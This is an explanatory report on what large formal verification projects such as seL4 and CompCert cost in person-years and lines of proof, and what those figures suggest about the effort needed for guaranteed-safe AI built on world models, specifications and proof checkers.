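# What large verification and formalization projects cost, and what that implies for guaranteed-safe AI

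## What guaranteed-safe AI would need, and how proof effort is counted

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a mathematical proof, rather than testing alone, shows that an AI system will keep within stated limits. The proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It shows that, under this model, the system meets a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Nobody has yet built a world model and specification for an AI system that acts broadly in the world, so nobody knows how much work that would take.

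The closest evidence comes from two older practices, formal verification and formalization. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program or chip meets a precise description of its behaviour. In formalization, people rewrite mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A handful of projects are large enough to learn from: seL4 (the core of an operating system), CompCert (a compiler for the C language), Flyspeck (a proof about the densest way to pack spheres) and mathlib (a shared library of mathematics). Guesses about guaranteed-safe AI usually start from the effort these projects took, though it is debatable how well a compiler stands in for a model of the physical world.

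### The three parts, worked on a water tank

Dalrymple and his sixteen co-authors want proofs because tests can miss things. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative combines the world model and the specification with a verifier, which produces or checks the proof that the specification holds in the world model.

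A tank of water shows all three at a size that fits on a page. The example comes from Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, a paper on proving things about machines that software controls. A controller reads the water level x and sets the net flow f, in litres per second, with a negative f draining the tank. It acts again after at most ε seconds. The world model is one equation, x′ = f: the level changes at the rate of the flow. After t seconds the level is therefore x + f·t. The specification is 0 ≤ x ≤ m at all times, where m is the most the tank can hold. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

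−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the controller acts every 10 seconds, and the level is 95 litres. The largest flow allowed is then (100 − 95)/10 = 0.5 litres per second, which would fill the tank in exactly 10 seconds.

The proof is by induction. The level starts between 0 and m by assumption. Suppose that x ≤ m when the controller acts, and let t ≤ ε be the time elapsed since then. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise, so it stays at or below m. If f is positive, then f·t ≤ f·ε ≤ m − x, so x + f·t ≤ m. The level is therefore still at most m when the controller next acts, and the tank never overflows.

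The lower limit, by contrast, holds whatever the controller does. Mitsch and Platzer's model lets the equation run only while x ≥ 0, since a tank's level cannot be negative, so no run of the model can violate that half of the specification. This is fine for a tank, but the theorem would not help an engineer who worried about a pump running dry, although "the level never goes below zero" might sound as if it would.

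The general definition has the same structure, and Dalrymple and colleagues express it as functions. They use "policy" to mean the rule by which the AI system picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | In the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | A set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation | From x, f and t, the single outcome x + f·t |
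| Safety specification | A policy and a world model | A number between 0 and 1 | 1 if every run keeps 0 ≤ x ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
| Verifier | A policy and a world model | A range that contains or estimates the specification's number | Exactly 1, by the induction above |

The system counts as guaranteed safe when the verifier's output falls within a range that people have agreed to accept. A full proof is the strongest case, but a sound upper bound on the probability of harm also qualifies. The world model returns a set of distributions because its builders may not know the odds of some events at all, so the guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set.

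Dalrymple and colleagues add two demands that are much harder to meet outside the tank example. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The tank example includes extra possibilities on a small scale. At 20 litres, the controller's limit permits 8 litres per second, although Mitsch and Platzer assume a pipe that carries only one. The proof therefore harmlessly covers flows that cannot occur.

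### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived the earliest one in the second half of the 1960s, according to Dechesne and Nederpelt's *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*. Current proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The user states a theorem and supplies the steps of its proof, often as short commands that the program expands into many elementary inferences. A small core of the program, called the kernel, checks each inference against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

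Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle, and they note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do the checking. They are therefore willing to let an untrusted AI system write the proofs, since nobody needs to understand a proof or trust its author if the checker is sound.

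The checker's guarantee is narrow. *Formal vs informal proof*, from Trinity College Dublin, points out that mechanical checking secures the step from hypotheses to conclusions under any interpretation, so the tank proof would hold equally well if x were a bank balance. Suppose the level sensor reads 3 litres low. When the tank holds 98 litres, the controller reads 95, chooses 0.5 litres per second and adds 5 litres, which brings the total to 103 and overflows the tank, even though the proof is still correct. The induction would also go through if someone typed m = 110 for a 100-litre tank.

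Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if the real system departs from the model. Their remedy is a monitor that runs alongside the controller, compares each reading with the level that x + f·t predicts, and switches to a safe fallback when the two differ by more than some tolerance. The monitor would catch a leak but not the faulty sensor above, because a constant error of 3 litres cancels out when one reading is compared with the next. Their guarantee also requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model between readings.

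Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million, which sounds optimistic for a model of a tank, the bound for a controller that acts every 10 seconds is about 99.1% over a day (8,640 steps) and about 4% over a year (some 3.15 million steps). The 4% is only a lower bound, and the tank will probably do much better, but the proof itself gives no reason to expect that.

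Verified software has the same limits. The seL4 project still tests its verified code, partly because the proof leaves some code as an assumption.

### Units of effort

Accounts of proof effort often use four measures. The figures in *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, illustrate three of them.

A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so five people working for five years do 25 person-years of work. The group estimates that designing, documenting, implementing and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years.

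Lines of proof measure how much people wrote for the proof assistant. The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines when the group first completed it in 2009, after 25 person-years of work, which is about 8,000 lines per person-year. This rate isn't fixed, because the 25 person-years include new research, tools and libraries. The group thinks it would need less than 10 person-years to do the proof again, which would raise the rate to more than 20,000 lines per person-year.

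The proof-to-code ratio is the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of code proved correct. For seL4 this is 200,000 / 7,500, or about 27. Dividing by all 8,700 lines of C in the kernel would give 23, but the 2009 proof did not cover 1,200 of them (the start-up code). The proof's line count also depends on the date, because the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015 as the group added features and further proofs.

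The de Bruijn factor is the equivalent for mathematics, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary text it formalizes. De Bruijn had noticed that the formal version was perhaps 10 or 20 times as long, and that this ratio stayed the same from the start of a book to its end. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured the ratio in *The De Bruijn Factor*. For a formalized textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, he got 736 / 189 = 3.9 from the file sizes in kilobytes. He then compressed both files, so that long variable names and blank space would not count, and got 155 / 42 = 3.7.

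"About four" has since become the number people quote, but it deserves some suspicion. Wiedijk's later tally, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, runs from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for a piece of topology, and he suspects that people pick texts whose difficulty suits their system, which keeps the factor near four. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2020), one user measured a short Lean proof at 5,931 / 1,159 bytes, or 5.1. Another warned against counting supporting library code unless the informal text also contains it. That exclusion is reasonable for comparing proof assistants but not for predicting a budget, because somebody has to write the library.

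Neither ratio applies easily to guaranteed-safe AI. The proof-to-code ratio is based on lines of code, and a neural network is mostly numbers. Wiedijk says the de Bruijn factor can be measured objectively only when the formalizer starts from an existing text. Physics has such texts, but no textbook sets out what counts as harm to a person in the detail a formalizer needs.

### The inference from past projects

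Dalrymple and colleagues end their paper cautiously: with a concerted research effort, "significant progress could be made". One of the lead authors was bolder when he announced it. With a sufficient push, he wrote, the strategy could plausibly be in place on a "moderately short time scale", perhaps with no new fundamental insights, only better versions of existing techniques. The case against that optimism is short:

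1. Large verified artefacts took many person-years of expert work.
2. A world model and specification good enough for a useful AI system would be at least as large.
3. So they would take at least as long to build, unless AI changes the rate.

The premise about past projects is the least controversial. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that proving even fairly simple properties of software imposes "a very high burden", because the work needs rare specialists.

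People can reasonably disagree about size. Some of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues list need enormous models, such as one of the human body for a medical adviser or one of the climate for a system that proposes geoengineering. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme that Dalrymple used to direct, calls for infrastructure for formal work "potentially several orders of magnitude larger" than anything done so far. Even a project ten times the size of seL4 would take 250 person-years at seL4's pace, if effort grew in proportion to length.

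Dalrymple and colleagues stress, however, that a world model need not be complete, and they name targets that need little modelling, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The amount of modelling depends on how the requirement is worded. The specification can be short if the synthesizer only has to refuse a fixed list of sequences, but it would need a theory of disease if the synthesizer had to refuse anything that would make people ill.

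They also keep the model small where people are involved by allowing a person to do anything within some range and proving safety for all of it. In the tank example, suppose a passer-by can open a tap that adds up to 1 litre per second. The model grows by one term, and the controller's upper limit becomes (m − x)/ε − 1. At 95 litres that is −0.5, so the controller has to drain water, and from 90 litres upward it may never add any. The proof is hardly longer, but the controller can no longer fill the top tenth of the tank, a loss that person-years don't measure.

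"Moderately short" refers to calendar time, which depends on how many people can work at once as well as on total effort. Fifty people could do 250 person-years of work in five years if the work divides cleanly among them and fifty qualified people exist. The scarcity of specialists makes the second condition doubtful. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that much of the work has to be done only once, because when the specifications and proof methods exist, checking the next AI system against them should take far less effort. That would reduce the effort per system but not the wait for the first one.

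The remaining factor is the rate of proof effort. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to train AI systems to write proofs, rather than have people write them all by hand. These systems would work only with mathematics and a proof checker, translating the existing literature into formal statements and proving them, with each success becoming training data for the next attempt. The British programme has since gone further in the same direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved so fast that the programme would stop investing in specialised ones and instead work on tools for the general systems to use. Ammann's plan moves £18 million accordingly.

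If that bet succeeds, the figure of 8,000 lines a year will no longer apply. An AI system can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is right, but no comparable check exists for the equation x′ = f. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and people would still have to read those.

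## seL4 and CompCert: the cost of verifying software

The seL4 figure of 8,000 lines of proof per person-year includes time spent on tools and kernel design as well as proof, and much of the proof concerned the whole program rather than individual lines of code. CompCert's developers spent far less time in total and divided it differently. Anyone using these figures to estimate the effort for a world model needs to know how the time was divided and what the published totals leave out.

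### The chain of proofs in seL4

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the computer from a mistake in it. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be as small as possible. It manages memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while device drivers and almost everything else run outside it. It is still complex, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

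The team proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what a written description of the kernel allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three versions of the kernel, all expressed in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A program generated it from a prototype the team wrote in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The third version is the C code, which another program translates into Isabelle.

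The scheduler shows how the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code differ. It picks the next thread (a running program, or part of one) to get the processor. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or a special idle thread. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready thread. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

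One program refines another if every behaviour of the first is also a behaviour of the second. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. For each proof, they defined a relation R between the states of the more detailed program and those of the less detailed one. They showed that whenever R links a detailed state s to a less detailed state σ, and the detailed program can move from s to s′, the less detailed program can move from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′.

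Suppose R pairs each thread in s with the same thread in σ, and the scheduler searches its queues, finds thread T and switches to it. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, so it can pick T too, and the new states match again. This argument requires that T is ready, which the code tests before it switches. It also requires that the queue entry is a thread and not some other piece of memory. The code doesn't test that, so the team had to prove it as an invariant, a property that holds in every state the kernel can reach.

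Proving invariants takes a lot of work because they concern the whole kernel. If the queue is a linked list in memory, any function that writes through a pointer could corrupt it, including functions that have nothing to do with scheduling. The team therefore had to prove, function by function, that the list stays intact. *seL4*, an earlier and shorter account by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports about 75 invariants for the abstract specification and about 80 for the executable one. The first refinement proof took 8 person-years, of which 80% went into invariants and 20% into showing that the two versions correspond, which is what most people would think of as the proof.

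Many of the invariants exist because the kernel has to be fast. For example, before it reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to that block. Searching everything would be slow, so seL4 compares pointers instead, which is a valid test only because a family of invariants holds about how the kernel records access to memory. A team at UCLA that tried to verify a Unix kernel in the 1970s also found that invariants took most of the effort. According to Klein and colleagues, the team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the implementation proofs in 5 person-years, and its kernel ran about ten times slower because of simplifications that the proof required.

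The second refinement, from the executable specification to C, needed a mathematical account of what C code means, which the team had to develop themselves. Their model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes, with no information about types, and defines how numbers and structures are laid out in those bytes. A model in which every location has a fixed type would have been easier to use but wrong, because kernel code deliberately treats the same bytes as different types. The team then proved rules that let them reason about most of the code as if locations did have fixed types, though every pointer access still requires a small proof that the address is valid. The memory model is the part of seL4 closest to a world model, because it describes the environment in which the code runs.

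The team also saved effort because it could change the software it was verifying. It left multiprocessor machines out of scope, because proofs about concurrent programs are much harder. It kept interrupts switched off during most kernel operations and moved device drivers out of the kernel. The programmers avoided some features of C, such as taking the address of a local variable. During the first refinement, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed design errors, and the rest only made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues say that being able to rearrange the code was essential to finishing on time.

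Checking the C code revealed 144 defects beyond the 16 that testing and student projects had already found. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The team found no flawed algorithms at this stage because the first refinement had already exposed them.

### Where the person-years went

Published totals for seL4 range from 8 to 25 person-years because they cover different things. Toby (2015), a member of the team, told the project's mailing list to treat the 2014 paper as authoritative rather than the often-quoted figure of 25 person-years. The breakdown below is from that paper.

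| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| C implementation | 0.2 |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 0.2 |
| First refinement proof, including invariants | 8 |
| Second refinement proof, down to C | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Building the kernel therefore took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. The figure of "about 12" sometimes quoted comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, which gives it for the verification of this particular kernel. It is close to the 11.5 person-years spent on the two refinement proofs and the two specifications. Klein's total of 25 also counts exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, which probably explains most of the 2.3 person-year difference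 from the 22.7 counted here.

Klein and colleagues expect that, if the same team did it again, it would need 2 person-years for a new kernel and 6 for the proof. The total of 8 is in line with Klein's "10, maybe 8" and the project website's "under 10". Most of the reduction comes from not having to build the tools again, and the rest from roughly halving the proof effort. Klein's estimate is for the same team and a similar code base, so it includes what they had learned. A new team with the same tools would presumably take longer.

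All these figures are approximate, despite the decimals. The team recorded hours week by week only for some later proofs, and Klein and colleagues describe the figures for the original proof as "rough, conservative estimates". The recorded hours for the security proofs were lower than the team's earlier estimates, so the 20.5 may be somewhat high.

Work on the kernel and its first proof ran from April 2005 to July 2009 and took 22.7 person-years, equivalent to an average of about five people working full time.

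The first refinement took 110,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof and the second took 55,000, which leaves about 35,000 for frameworks, libraries and automatically generated proofs. The tools and libraries therefore account for less than a fifth of the lines, but they took 44% of the proof effort (9 of 20.5 person-years). An estimate that multiplies expected lines by a fixed rate will undercount this groundwork, which will be substantial for a project in a field without existing tools.

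### Cost per line, and the comparison with certification

Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of C for all 22.7 person-years, and at $127 per line for the hypothetical 8 person-years. Klein had earlier given $700 per line for 25 person-years and less than $350 for 12. The later estimate for the full effort is about half the earlier one, mostly because it assumes a lower cost per person-year. Multiplying $362 by 8,700 lines and dividing by 22.7 gives about $139,000 per person-year, while Klein's earlier figures imply about $250,000.

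microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, also wrongly describes the "under $400 a line" figure as excluding the one-off investment in tools and libraries. The $362 in the 2014 paper the post refers to covers all 22.7 person-years, including the 9 spent on tools.

The team compares these numbers with $1,000 a line, its rule of thumb for conventional certification of highly secure software. That figure is for level six of the seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. For seL4's 8,700 lines, it would give $8.7 million, against about $3.1 million at $362 a line. The 2014 paper also corrects "an embarrassing typo" in the team's 2009 paper, which had put the certification cost at $10,000 a line.

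The $1,000 figure has a thin basis. According to microkerneldude, it comes from an estimate by Green Hills, a software company, for its own microkernel, and it covers design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification. The seL4 figure excludes evaluation and certification. Klein concedes that the comparison "is not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria deal mainly with security properties rather than full correctness, and because verification is only one part of getting a certificate. But he argues that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of the process.

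The comparison also depends on the price of a person-year. At $250,000 a year, the 22.7 person-years would cost about $650 a line. Adding the 8.5 person-years of later proofs described below, some of which cover security properties that a certifier would ask about, raises the cost to about $900. On those assumptions, most of the advantage is gone even before the cost of certification is included. At the 2014 paper's price, the same work costs about $500 a line, half the rule of thumb. Proof therefore seems able to compete with the most demanding conventional process, but these figures don't justify the claim that it costs a third as much.

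The gap is larger in comparison with ordinary software. SLOCCount, which estimates development effort from the number of lines of code, gives 4 person-years for a kernel of seL4's size without any special assurance. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family, took about 6. The 22.7 person-years are roughly four to six times as much, while the forecast of 8 is twice SLOCCount's estimate. According to microkerneldude, Pistachio's figure leaves out later debugging, which a verified kernel largely avoids.

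### Later proofs and upkeep

After 2009 the team extended the proof in several directions, with much less effort than the original took. They first extended it to security by proving integrity, which means roughly that a program cannot change data without authorisation. This took 7.4 person-months, which Klein and colleagues estimate at a tenth of what a proof directly on the C code would have taken. The team could work entirely on the abstract specification because refinement guarantees that properties of this kind also hold for the C code.

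Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn what it is not allowed to read, took 40.7 person-months, more than five times as long. Refinement does not automatically preserve it. The abstract scheduler could pick any ready thread, so an implementation that chose threads based on a secret bit would still be a correct refinement, even though its choices would reveal the bit. The team had to remove such freedom from the specification and then repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proofs themselves took 20.4, and work on the scheduler took another 1.8. The specification had been complete for one purpose but was too loose for proving confidentiality, even though the team had written every line of the system.

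Other extensions dealt with gaps in the original theorem. The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct. Two people spent about 2 person-years showing that the machine code does what the C model predicts, using automatic solvers outside Isabelle. The method did not yet work for all of the compiler's stronger optimisations. Another 2 person-years went into a formal language for describing how a system built on seL4 shares out access rights, and a proof that connects it to the kernel. One engineer verified the fast path, 287 lines of hand-tuned C that handle the most common kind of message, in 5 person-months and 5,913 lines of proof.

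These projects add 8.5 person-years and bring the total to about 31. Klein and colleagues still assume that the hardware, the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. Verification also slowed seL4's message delivery. When they published, the verified fast path took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, compared with 188 for their best unverified version. Fixing several rare defects uncovered by the proof of the fast path also added cycles.

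Upkeep depends much more on what a change touches than on how long it is:

- Small local optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a quarter of a person-month to prove.
- Interrupts and memory address spaces, which the team added to its first, limited kernel, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
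- A new kind of access right, created on the fly when a message arrives, altered less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, 17% of the effort spent until then.

The last change broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Five percent of 8,700 lines is 435, so the change took at least 2.3 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with about 1.4 for the original verification. Redesigning the scheduler similarly took 9 person-months because it introduced an invariant that every kernel operation had to respect.

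Nobody has published a yearly total for upkeep. Gerwin (2015), writing for the team on the project's mailing list, said it had updated the proofs continually since 2009. He called this "significant work", though the team believed it could keep going, and described predicting the effort of a re-proof as "a bit of a black art". New features that outsiders want verified have to come with funding, and some experimental ones wait a long time on an unverified branch. Verification also saves the team some work, because the verified code has almost no bugs to fix, and bug fixes are a frequent reason to change software.

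microkerneldude describes a way to cut costs without any AI. The same group designed Cogent, a programming language restricted enough that its compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is right, so that people only have to verify the higher-level program. On two operations of a file system, the effort fell from seL4's 1.4 person-years per 1,000 lines to 0.6. Those were 500 lines in all, in software that divides into parts more easily than a microkernel does, and the file systems written in Cogent used about twice as much processor time as those written in C.

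Klein thought that verifying the full behaviour of systems with millions of lines was infeasible, and proposed to verify less. One example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code, which the designers assume to be hostile. seL4 confines them, and the only other component that must be trusted is a program of about 2,000 lines that switches between the networks. The effort of proof then depends on those 2,000 lines rather than on the Linux code. Whether an AI system can have such a small trusted part depends on the specification, since a barrier between networks is much easier to describe than acceptable behaviour in a city.

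### CompCert: a proof for each pass

The seL4 team first tried to remove the compiler from its assumptions by using CompCert, whose developers had already proved it correct. The kernel crashed when compiled with CompCert because the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, relied on behavior of the previous compiler that the C standard does not guarantee. The team fixed this easily, but seL4 also converts integers into pointers, which its own model of C allows and CompCert's, as the team understood it, does not. The team therefore could not simply combine the two proofs, which was one reason it spent its 2 person-years on the machine code instead.

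A compiler is a natural target for proof because a bug in it can introduce errors into a correct program. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy proved that CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. He defined a program's behaviour as what an outside observer could notice, namely whether the program stops, runs forever or goes wrong, and which inputs and outputs occur along the way. Requiring the source program S and the compiled program T to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict, because the C language sometimes leaves a choice open, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, and the compiler may settle it. A compiler may also remove an error, for example by deleting a division by zero whose result S never uses.

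Leroy's theorem therefore has this form:

if the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, and S has a behaviour B that is not "going wrong", then T has behaviour B.

This version relies on languages in which each program has only one behaviour for given inputs, as CompCert's did. The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong. *The structure of CompCert*, by AbsInt, which sells the compiler, gives the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might stop normally or jump to an unpredictable address, and neither result would contradict the theorem. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, as Leroy points out. He leaves it to ordinary testing to check whether CompCert compiles the programs people care about.

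In 2009 CompCert translated C into machine-level code for the PowerPC processor in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages. Each pass makes one kind of change and has its own proof. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. The proof for each pass uses a simulation argument like seL4's. Leroy defines a relation between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, and shows that each step of the original corresponds to steps of the transformed program that have the same visible effects and end in related states.

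He works through register allocation, the pass that decides which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Before this pass, a program can use any number of named values. For example, if a program sets x to 5, sets y to x + 1, and then prints y, the compiler can put x and y in the same register because nothing uses x after the second step.

Leroy's relation requires a named value to equal the content of its register only while that value is live, meaning that the program may still read it before overwriting it. Before the second step only x is live, and both x and the shared register hold 5. After it only y is live, and both y and the register hold 6, so the relation holds at both points. A relation that covered every named value would fail after the second step, because x is still 5 in the original program, even though the compiled program correctly prints 6.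 Finding the right relation was the hard part of the proof, and Leroy found the rest to be a routine check of each kind of instruction.

CompCert also avoids some proofs. Choosing which values share a register amounts to colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour, and good methods for this are hard to prove correct. Leroy left the colouring to an unverified program, then wrote a simple checker to test each result and proved the checker correct. If the check fails, compilation stops. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same arrangement for proofs that AI systems write.

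### What CompCert cost and what it left unproved

The 2009 version of CompCert had 42,000 lines, written in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), and took about 3 person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, or about 5,900. The definitions of the languages made up 10%, about 4,200, and the remaining 76%, about 31,900, were proof. That is 5.4 lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with about 27 for seL4.

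The difference comes partly from how CompCert was written, so it does not mean that compilers are five times easier to verify. Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq's own functional language and generated the final program from it. He could therefore reason about the code directly as mathematics, without the kind of memory model that seL4's C code needed. CompCert does include a memory model, but it describes the programs that the compiler translates.

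CompCert's proof also divides well into separate parts. Each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, and each intermediate language took between 300 and 600. A new pass needs a new relation and a new proof, but the proofs of other passes don't change as long as the languages between them stay the same. In seL4, a new invariant concerns almost every function. This contrast probably matters more than either ratio for estimating the effort of verifying a world model, because that effort would depend on whether the model splits into independent parts, as CompCert does, or has parts that all affect one another, as in seL4.

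CompCert later grew to 100,000 lines and six person-years of work, according to AbsInt, with 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages. This implies that the second 3 person-years produced about 58,000 lines, somewhat more than the first 3. The comparison is rough because Leroy excluded comments and blank lines, and AbsInt does not explain its count. AbsInt also gives no breakdown, so the split of 14, 10 and 76% applies only to 2009. In Leroy's small set of tests, CompCert's output ran only 12% slower than that of GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level.

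Leroy listed what a CompCert user still had to trust. The parser, which turns C text into a structure the compiler can work on, was unverified, as were a type checker, a step that simplified the code, the assembler and the linker. A user also had to trust Rocq itself and the software that turned the Rocq code into a working program. He thought the most delicate item was the formal meaning of C and of the PowerPC instructions. If those definitions differ from C as programmers use it or from how the chips behave, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the real languages. He suggested checking the definitions through expert review, testing and proofs that link independent definitions, and noted that review and testing provide confidence but no formal guarantee.

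The developers have since extended the proof to more of the compiler. CompCert's release notes list a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and verified handling of bit fields (values packed into parts of a machine word) in 2021. The reported faults were in parts the proof does not cover. The 2023 release fixed what the notes call minor issues "in the unverified C front-end", fourteen years after Leroy named that part as a gap, and the seL4 crash came from the linking stage. AbsInt now sells a separate tool that compares the finished PowerPC program with CompCert's output, but AbsInt does not claim to have proved the tool itself correct.

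Official acceptance of CompCert took longer than its proof. In 2017 the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert for a project in the nuclear industry. According to AbsInt, which has an interest in the claim, this reduced development time and cost. In March 2026, eighteen years after the first public release, CompCert's developers announced its qualification for a flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. They report that this was the first time the use of a compiler earned credit toward certification under the main aviation software standard and its supplements on formal methods and software tools. AbsInt carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus. The developers call it "a huge effort" but have not published a figure in person-years.

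That missing figure also matters for seL4's cost comparison. CompCert's proof took six person-years, and someone then had to persuade the regulators that it justified trust in the compiler. A guaranteed-safe AI system that needs a regulator's approval would require both kinds of work, and only the first has a published figure.

Both projects also finished, which makes them an unrepresentative sample. Klein and colleagues describe Verisoft XT, which set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer. The project eventually gave up on that proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised version. Comparisons of effort per line leave out its person-years because the proof was never completed.

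The table below compares the two projects. The seL4 rate for the whole project includes time spent building the kernel and the tools. CompCert's rates also include time spent on the compiler and its libraries, but they count lines of the compiler and language definitions as well as lines of proof. Counting only the 31,900 lines of proof lowers CompCert's 2009 rate from 14,000 to about 10,600 lines per person-year.

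| Project and scope | Code | Proof | Person-years | Lines of proof per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 to 2009, everything | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | about 200,000 lines | 22.7 | about 8,800 |
| seL4 to 2009, the two refinement proofs only | the same | about 165,000 lines | 11 | about 15,000 |
| seL4 fast path | 287 lines of C | 5,913 lines | 0.4 | about 14,000 |
| CompCert, 2009 | about 5,900 lines of Rocq | 42,000 lines, including code and definitions | 3 | about 14,000 |
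| CompCert, later figures | not published separately | 100,000 lines, including code and definitions | 6 | about 17,000 |

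## How proof effort grows with the size of the specification

Extrapolating from seL4 or CompCert to larger projects requires knowing how proof length depends on the size of the specification and how person-years depend on proof length. The estimate of 250 person-years for a project ten times the size of seL4 assumes that both relations are linear. The seL4 group measured both and found that effort grows linearly with proof length, but proof length grows nonlinearly with the size of the statement being proved.

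### Effort and proof length

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compares person-weeks of effort with lines of proof for nine pieces of one project, seL4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes the nine as six proofs and three specifications. A straight line accounts for about 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). The 2014 paper also reports an R² of 0.93 for 24 individual contributions, based on the change history of the proof files and the engineers' own reports of their effort.

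The two lines have quite different slopes, probably because the change history includes lines that were later rewritten or deleted, and the final files do not. A rate in lines per person-year therefore means little without the method of counting.

The seL4 totals fit a straight line fairly well. The two refinement proofs and the fast path were all written at between 13,750 and 18,300 lines per person-year, although the longest has nearly 19 times as many lines as the shortest. But one group wrote all of them in one proof assistant, and with only nine points, one or two large proofs can be the main reason a line fits well.

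A planner also needs something to measure before the proof exists. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) tried two candidates on the requests that programs can make of the seL4 kernel. For each request, they cut the code down to the part that handles it and counted the lines. The length of the abstract specification had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the C code. Function points, a standard way of sizing software from its written requirements, had a correlation of only 0.19, though the team had to count them from the user manual because seL4 had no requirements document. If this result holds elsewhere, planners can't size a world model from a description in ordinary language, and won't have a usable estimate until someone has written a good part of the formal specification.

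### Statement size and proof size

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, studied how well the size of a lemma's statement predicts the length of its proof. Lemmas are smaller theorems used to build a large proof.

They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. In the water tank example, the statement "the controller keeps the tank safe" directly uses the definitions of the controller and safety. Safety depends on the tank's capacity, and the controller depends on the capacity and on the interval between its actions. The statement's size is four, because capacity counts only once. For the proof, they counted every line needed to prove the lemma, including the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on. Otherwise, a lemma that follows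 in two lines from a theorem with a very long proof would count as only two lines.

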